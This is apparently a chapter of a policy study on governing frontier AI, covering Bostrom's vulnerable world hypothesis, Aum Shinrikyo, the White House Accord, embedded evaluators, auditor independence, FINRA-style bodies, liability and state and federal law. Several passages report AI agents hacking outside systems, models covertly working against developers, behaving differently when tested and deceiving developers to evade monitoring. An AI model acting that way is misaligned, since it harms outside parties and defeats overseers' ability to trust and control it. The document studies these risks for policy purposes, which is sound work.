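### The semi-anarchic default condition

The three remedies work only on people who care about the common good. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what happens when some people don't. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have eliminated those materials, and sooner or later someone would have published the method. Bostrom considers it lucky that a real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard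 to make.

His hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. The condition has three features:

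- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

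A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom compares two weapons, either of which a group of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But a disease that could kill billions after a single release would probably end civilisation within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

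Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His general solution is much stronger global governance and policing, including the capacity to watch everyone all the time, which he acknowledges a despotic government could abuse. Whether such drastic measures are necessary depends partly on how destructive groups, such as his example of Aum Shinrikyo, behave in practice.

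### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could help avert an apocalypse, then that it was inevitable and only they would survive, and finally that they should bring it about. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the group spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then, its members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer acting for members' families, and the lawyer's wife and baby son.

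Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and many more in Russia. Its estimated wealth that year was ¥100 billion, then roughly $1 billion, up from about ¥430 million in 1989, according to an article reposted by the Cult Education Institute. Members handed over their possessions, and the group ran businesses. It looked for uranium in Australia, bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and sent people to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines.

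Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme was more serious, but it failed completely. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with former leaders, some on death row, reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). The group tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and sprayed large quantities of liquid around Tokyo from trucks and a rooftop. There is no evidence that it harmed anyone. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but did not become ill.

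Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the group never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even if it had, its crude production and spraying methods would probably have failed. The head of the programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral research on viruses, but he lacked practical skill in working with bacteria, which people learn mainly by doing. Asahara concluded that Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to mislead groups like his.

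The chemical programme succeeded in making sarin, a nerve gas, which Aum released in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people at the time and injuring more than 200. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article about a book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the police investigation. Even with about $1 billion and several years of work, Aum caused far less harm than Bostrom's definition of devastation requires.

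The police had several chances to stop Aum. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for land fraud, without knowing that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air around one of its buildings. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

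Within a month of the Matsumoto attack, police in Nagano had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum front company, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). On 1 January 1995, *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported sarin residue in the soil outside an Aum facility. Police planned to search the group's sites as early as 22 March, two days after the Tokyo subway attack. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025), "We didn't expect an attack." In The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, he blames "indecision" and says the police could have searched before finishing their investigations.

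Japanese law contributed to the delay. According to a summary held by NCJRS, a US government library on criminal justice, Japan afterwards banned making or possessing sarin and changed laws that had kept the police out of religious organisations' affairs. Regional police forces had also shared information poorly.

Aum is good evidence for Bostrom's third feature, since a rich and technically skilled group wanted to bring about the end of the world. It is weaker evidence that only constant surveillance could stop such a group. The police already had strong clues, and even an arrest for an unrelated fraud interrupted the weapons work. But Aum was large and clumsy, and its neighbours could smell what it was doing. If an AI model could do much of the work that Aum's scientists did, a later group might need fewer people and make fewer visible mistakes.

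### Whether a head start protects people

Aum could not have afforded to build a frontier model, and neither could a small group today. That expense protects people from dangers that only the newest models pose, until a developer publishes the weights of a model that is dangerous enough, which may take only months. A group could also get help from inside a developer. After Aum apparently failed to steal anthrax from a laboratory, a sympathiser gave it access to a harmless vaccine strain. A sympathiser at an AI company might copy the weights of the company's best model for the group.

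A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. A developer can give a new model to software companies and public health agencies before anyone else, so that they can find and fix weaknesses. Bostrom recommends that protective technology arrive before the technology it protects against or, failing that, as soon as possible afterwards. The benefit depends on how long the defence takes. If attackers get an ability six months after defenders, a company that can update its software in one month has five months to spare, but a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment is exposed for six months. Vaccines also take time to manufacture and distribute, even if an AI model helps to design them quickly.

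Bostrom hopes for a period of several years in which only a few specialists can use a dangerous new technology and laboratories can screen their staff. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones much sooner than that. A head start also lasts only if every developer with a comparable model withholds it, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. And it offers little protection if a leading developer loses control of its newest system, because defenders may have nothing stronger to use against it.

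Very few people, religious or otherwise, want to destroy civilisation, and those who do usually lack the skill, money or helpers. Their rarity is a strong protection against most weapons, but not when one person can cause the harm alone and the means are easy to get. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, and could not be deterred. That would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The figure is a guess, but even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still be about 80 such people.

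He also argues that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with some future technology would take one person or a hundred thousand, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. The chance of that is about 6%, because a halving is about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale and the range has five steps.

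A regulator also couldn't easily identify the dangerous groups by their beliefs. Aum at first taught that its members could help prevent the apocalypse, and Tokyo's government recognised it as a religious corporation in 1989. A developer can also cause this kind of harm without wanting to destroy anything, for example by publishing a model's weights because it believes everyone should have them. A rule that binds nine developers out of ten may only delay the publication of such a model, so the rule's value depends on how much of the defence is ready when the tenth developer publishes.

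## Companies and industry bodies as regulators

Even a rule that only delays a dangerous release needs someone to write and enforce it. The developers are an obvious candidate, because they understand their models best and can stop a training run within minutes. But a regulator has to be independent of the developers and able to monitor and stop them, including those that would rather not take part. In 2026 the leading American companies promised to police themselves, while others proposed private bodies supervised by government.

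### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about a page long. Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The first five are all of the American frontier developers, and Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips.

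Each company promised four layers of controls, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. The company monitors its models during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

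Public companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but a financial auditor in the United States works to common accounting standards, a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has none of these safeguards. Business Standard points out that the Accord names no common auditor, sets no single method of testing and creates no legal duty. It also contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promise and no limit on how fast a company may develop its models.

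Trump called the agreement "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

The companies agreed to their first deadlines two months later, after a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they would form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

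An earlier set of promises gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% and the highest was OpenAI's 83%, but 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose, so the scores measure openness as well as conduct.

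The Accord's internal team might have helped before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI let a test run continue despite an alert. But a company that overrules its existing team could overrule this one as well. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

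### What company safety policies leave out

Most leading developers also have their own safety policy, which lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will apply when a model acquires them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a March 2026 paper, argues that these policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how companies and governments would respond together when prevention fails. Each company does too little emergency planning because much of the benefit goes to everyone else when one company pays for it. The paper recommends that companies make commitments in advance and agree on shared procedures and a permanent place to coordinate.

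The Hugging Face breach supports this diagnosis. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect the attack to its own agents. If every developer had agreed to search its logs within a day of such an announcement, OpenAI might have found the connection sooner. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading companies founded in 2023, lets members exchange information about threats and weaknesses, but it cannot punish a member that withholds information. Emergency planning is a promising task for an industry body because it costs little and gives no company a lead over the others.

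### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to unreleased models, training records and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that began as a non-profit and tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a developer's procedures as well as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

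Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted evaluators since the Accord, on very different terms.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks and practices, with six staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
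| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run in its first phase |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, with six staff for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
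| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the strongest of these. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR may object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as SecureBio, have far weaker rights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety without helping attackers or competitors.

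OpenAI's programme drew more criticism, partly because Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

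Redaction rules can matter as much as an evaluator's access. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps weaken its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain essential. It is useful because it at least lets readers know when to distrust a reassuring report.

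Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and deserves credit for letting them in voluntarily, but that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what it covers. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes largely match those the evaluators have announced.

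These evaluators can warn a company's managers and, within limits, the public, but none of them can order the company to stop a training run. Warnings might be enough to restrain a company that worries about its reputation or share price, but they would do little about a developer that never invited the evaluators in.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor. The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some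 of the measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is deceptive, and an auditor's bias is harder to detect when nobody can repeat the measurement.

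Letting companies choose their auditors makes dangerous models more likely to pass, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A company assigned one of them at random will get a false pass 10% of the time. If it can keep asking until one passes the model, it will get a false pass 41% of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the company deliberately looks for the most optimistic auditor.

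METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the companies' permission to do its work. A common fund could pay evaluators and a public body could assign them. Neither change would require officials to know how to test a model.

### Competition law and agreements to slow down

A few companies could ease the race by agreeing to a slower pace, but the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit output. A good motive is not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that this was an objection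 to competition itself, which the society should take to Congress.

Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rival companies. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using an agreement on pollution equipment to delay its development, and the carmakers settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing, with Daimler, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI developers to "pace" themselves could also protect the leaders from newcomers, or spare all of them the cost of better safeguards.

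Companies can develop shared tests, warn each other about attacks and jointly ask Congress for a law without much legal risk. Each can also decide on its own to wait, as Anthropic did in November. Two companies would take a much greater legal risk by explicitly agreeing that each will delay a model if the other does. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge an agreement, but state attorneys general and private parties could still sue.

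Government supervision can remove much of this risk. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the power to supervise them. So antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to private pacts, and an industry body under a public supervisor could do things its members could not do by themselves.

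### How FINRA binds brokers

The model American policymakers discuss most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business.

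FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, inspect them, fine them and ban individual brokers from the industry. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much power a private body can use without government control. A similar body for AI might therefore struggle to remove a company from the market within days.

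The threat of expulsion is a much stronger deterrent than most fines. In the earlier example, a company with $60 billion in revenue could bring in an extra $2 billion by skipping required tests, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught. Suspending its sales for two months would cost it $10 billion in revenue. With a one-in-four chance of suspension, its expected loss would be $2.5 billion, more than it would bring in by skipping the tests.

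On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Under the plan, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

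Hassabis's plan would adopt FINRA's most important feature, compulsory participation, but not at first. Until Congress or an agency makes the tests compulsory, a company can leave whenever a result would delay an important product. Unlike FINRA, which inspects firms' conduct all year, the plan would test models in the 30 days before release, so it would miss internal models such as the prototype in the Hugging Face breach.

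Nguyen and colleagues think a body like this could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but they list several open issues. The proposal doesn't settle how to fund the body or whether developers must guarantee it access. Tests of frontier models would soon uncover national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations have never done, and the body would become a prime target for spies. Allied governments might not accept tests designed by an American industry body. The science of testing is also immature, since benchmarks go out of date quickly and a certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next.

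They propose splitting the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Agreements would tie company funding to several years of access, including access to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either the money or the access. The proposal would also have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. That change would make the body more like FINRA than it is in Hassabis's own plan, and it would cover the internal stage where the most serious incident of 2026 began.

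### Private regulators that compete

FINRA has no competitor, whereas *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes several competing private regulators. A government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of serious security failures. It would license private regulators that showed they could achieve them, and every developer would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew licences from those that failed. Officials would need to measure outcomes but would not have to write detailed technical rules.

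Developers who can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes. That works fairly well for frequent harms, such as car accidents, because a lax regulator's record soon looks worse than the others', but it works badly for rare disasters. If a lax regulator raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its clients from 0.1% to 1%, it would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

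Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* and found another problem. If a government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies learn to behave just well enough to pass the checks they face, and the regulators lose their reason to develop better tests. The researchers recommend paying regulators by default and taking the reward away if they miss something they should have found.

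Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would license private bodies to certify developers. A developer that accepted a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If a body ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this protection, including those that had followed the rules. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

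California's SB 813, a bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, applied a similar idea. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would have to submit a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control. The attorney general would consider an organisation's independence from the AI industry, and could revoke its status if it lost that independence or a model it had certified caused significant harm. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

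Legal protection is a strong reward for a company that fears lawsuits. But if certification protects a developer from paying for harm, the developer has less financial reason to do more than the certificate requires, and injured people may get nothing. Ball's narrower protection, for misuse by customers, leaves developers responsible for more of what their own systems do. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not following a customer's orders, so his protection probably wouldn't have covered that attack. Neither scheme would attract a developer that has no American assets to lose in a lawsuit.

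### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can uncover information as well as punish. A plaintiff whose case survives its early stages can usually demand internal documents and question executives under oath, including about things an evaluator's contract puts off limits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Such a case can take years, though, and usually starts after the harm has occurred.

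Insurance can reduce risk before an accident happens, because insurers assess the risk before they sell a policy. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected steam boilers and paid for laboratories that tested electrical equipment. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI developer that didn't isolate its tests properly. If a policy pays up to $1 billion, and better isolation cuts the yearly chance of a full payout from 2% to 1%, expected payouts fall by $10 million a year. The insurer can then offer a discount of up to about that amount.

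If the accident would instead do $1 trillion of damage, the same precaution would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year. The discount would still be at most $10 million, because the insurer never pays more than $1 billion. Insurance therefore gives developers a fair reason to prevent moderate accidents but a very weak one to prevent disasters. Insurers also need data on past losses to set a price, and frontier AI has few such losses, so some insurers have excluded AI from ordinary business policies.

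The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. A developer would then pay for near misses while it still had the money. But courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts disagree enormously about such estimates.

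The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires each nuclear plant operator to buy private insurance, and all operators must contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than its insurance covers. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion, and operators are not liable for damage beyond that. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their reactors. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to inspect each other, but it would need a law to stop the most reckless developer from staying out.

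### Speed and expertise against independence

The best argument for private regulation is that governments are slow and short of experts. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. An industry body could change a test within weeks. It could also pay salaries closer to those at the leading developers.

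The nuclear industry shows that self-regulation can work. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect plants and gives each plant a grade. It reports the grades to chief executives in front of their peers, and a plant's grade affects its insurance premiums. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, although stricter public regulation was probably part of the reason.

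Self-regulation worked less well in the chemical industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks or real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than similar companies outside the programme. Poor performers may have joined for the good publicity. The nuclear operators had much stronger reasons to police each other, because one accident could turn the public against every plant, and a federal agency could close any of them.

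AI developers have something in common with both groups. There are few of them, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But nuclear plants rarely compete with one another for customers, so their engineers can share what they know. An AI company's methods are its main advantage over its rivals, so evaluators repeatedly face disputes about trade secrets.

The main argument against letting the industry lead is that it would be judging itself. Tabassi, who directs the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, and her two co-authors compare company-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities that the banks were selling, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Nguyen and colleagues accept that AI companies can supply most of the money and staff,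 but not a neutral party to bring everyone together. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board, but critics worry that those members develop conflicts of interest over time. Companies may also cite an industry body's standards to argue against a stricter law. Trump praised the Accord as "self-policing" while resisting calls for new rules.

So the evidence favours having private experts test the models, but giving the power to choose those experts and act on their findings to someone outside the companies. Speed matters less for those powers, because a public supervisor can assign an evaluator or suspend a sale without rewriting its rules each time a model changes.

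### Which developers an industry body would miss

FINRA regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed his fraud, one of the largest in history. He ran it through an investment advisory business that FINRA said was outside its jurisdiction. An industry body for AI could likewise miss serious misconduct outside its jurisdiction.

| Developer or model | The Accord | Hassabis's body, once compulsory | Compulsory regulatory market in the US |
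|---|---|---|---|
| American company's public model | Covered while the company keeps its promise | Covered | Covered |
| American company's internal model | Covered on paper | Missed unless the body's remit grows | Covered if the law includes internal use |
| Chinese company selling access in the US | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese company publishing weights | Missed | Can bind American firms that host or sell the model | The same |
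| Someone adapting downloaded weights in private | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The gap is smallest for dangers that only the newest models pose, because all five frontier companies are American and have signed the Accord. An industry body with legal backing could cover everything those companies release and, with a wider remit, their internal tests. It could also reach some foreign developers through the American market. A Chinese company that wants American customers would have to submit its models, and American cloud companies could refuse to host a model that had not passed.

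That pressure has little effect on a developer that gives its weights away. Z.ai could publish a successor to GLM-5.3 without American approval, and people could download it from servers in other countries. Since open-weight models trail the leading American models by only months, certification in the United States would not keep a dangerous ability from spreading for long. A developer that thought any delay was wrong would also avoid certification, unless it needed American customers or chips.

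If membership in an industry body is voluntary, the developers that gain most from ignoring its rules are the most likely to refuse to join, and they are the ones that most need regulating. FINRA solved this problem for American brokers only because Congress made membership a condition of doing business. An American AI body would need Congress to do the same for AI developers, and only the Chinese government could impose a similar condition on developers in China.

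## National governments as regulators and the limits of acting alone

Every frontier developer already has a government that could regulate it. The American government has authority over about half of the ten or so frontier developers, and the Chinese government has authority over the rest. Either government can inspect a data centre on its own territory, cut off its electricity or prosecute its managers. Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that no existing institution reaches all of the developers, is true of any single institution, but these two governments together reach all of them. By December 2026 neither country had a general law limiting how developers build frontier AI, although the European Union and three American states had passed narrower laws.

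### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act covers more models and a wider range of risks and harms than any American state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of the rules up to June 2026. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can extend these extra duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous. It can also demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the provider to withdraw the model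 from the EU.

These duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most leading American developers have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act exempts military uses, and it is weakest on internal development because it also exempts most research that never reaches the market. It would probably not have covered the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face breach.

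California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Only those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Only Illinois requires an outside evaluation. Lawmakers in California and New York dropped similar requirements from their bills.

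The Hugging Face breach may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. None of the three state laws requires official approval before a model is released. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

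China requires some providers to satisfy officials before a launch. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. But the assessment is mostly about content. Its technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". The rules also exempt models that developers don't offer to the public in China. Chinese officials can also put pressure on a company informally, so they have more control than the written rules give them.

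### How Washington acted without a statute

Without a general law on frontier AI, the Trump administration used executive orders, older laws and informal pressure. In April, officials began to consider reviewing models before release because Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws by itself. Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. He said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

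He signed a milder version on 2 June. The draft he rejected would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the final order allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes participation voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

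Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. It said the government had given no details of its security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

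Almost overnight, the government had stopped Anthropic, a leading company, from selling its best models, which is strong evidence against the claim that officials are always too slow. But the method depended on Anthropic keeping the weights on its own servers. American export rules generally do not cover published software, so a similar letter would have been much less useful against an open-weight model.

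The government's methods also made it hard for companies to know the rules. In August ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that affected companies had no due process and that the legal basis might be weak. Companies can't prepare for a test without knowing the criteria, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker.

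In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on what role the government should play. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force also told developers to report incidents, warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No statute makes the Force a regulator, but its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and take them to court.

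### Competing plans for a federal law

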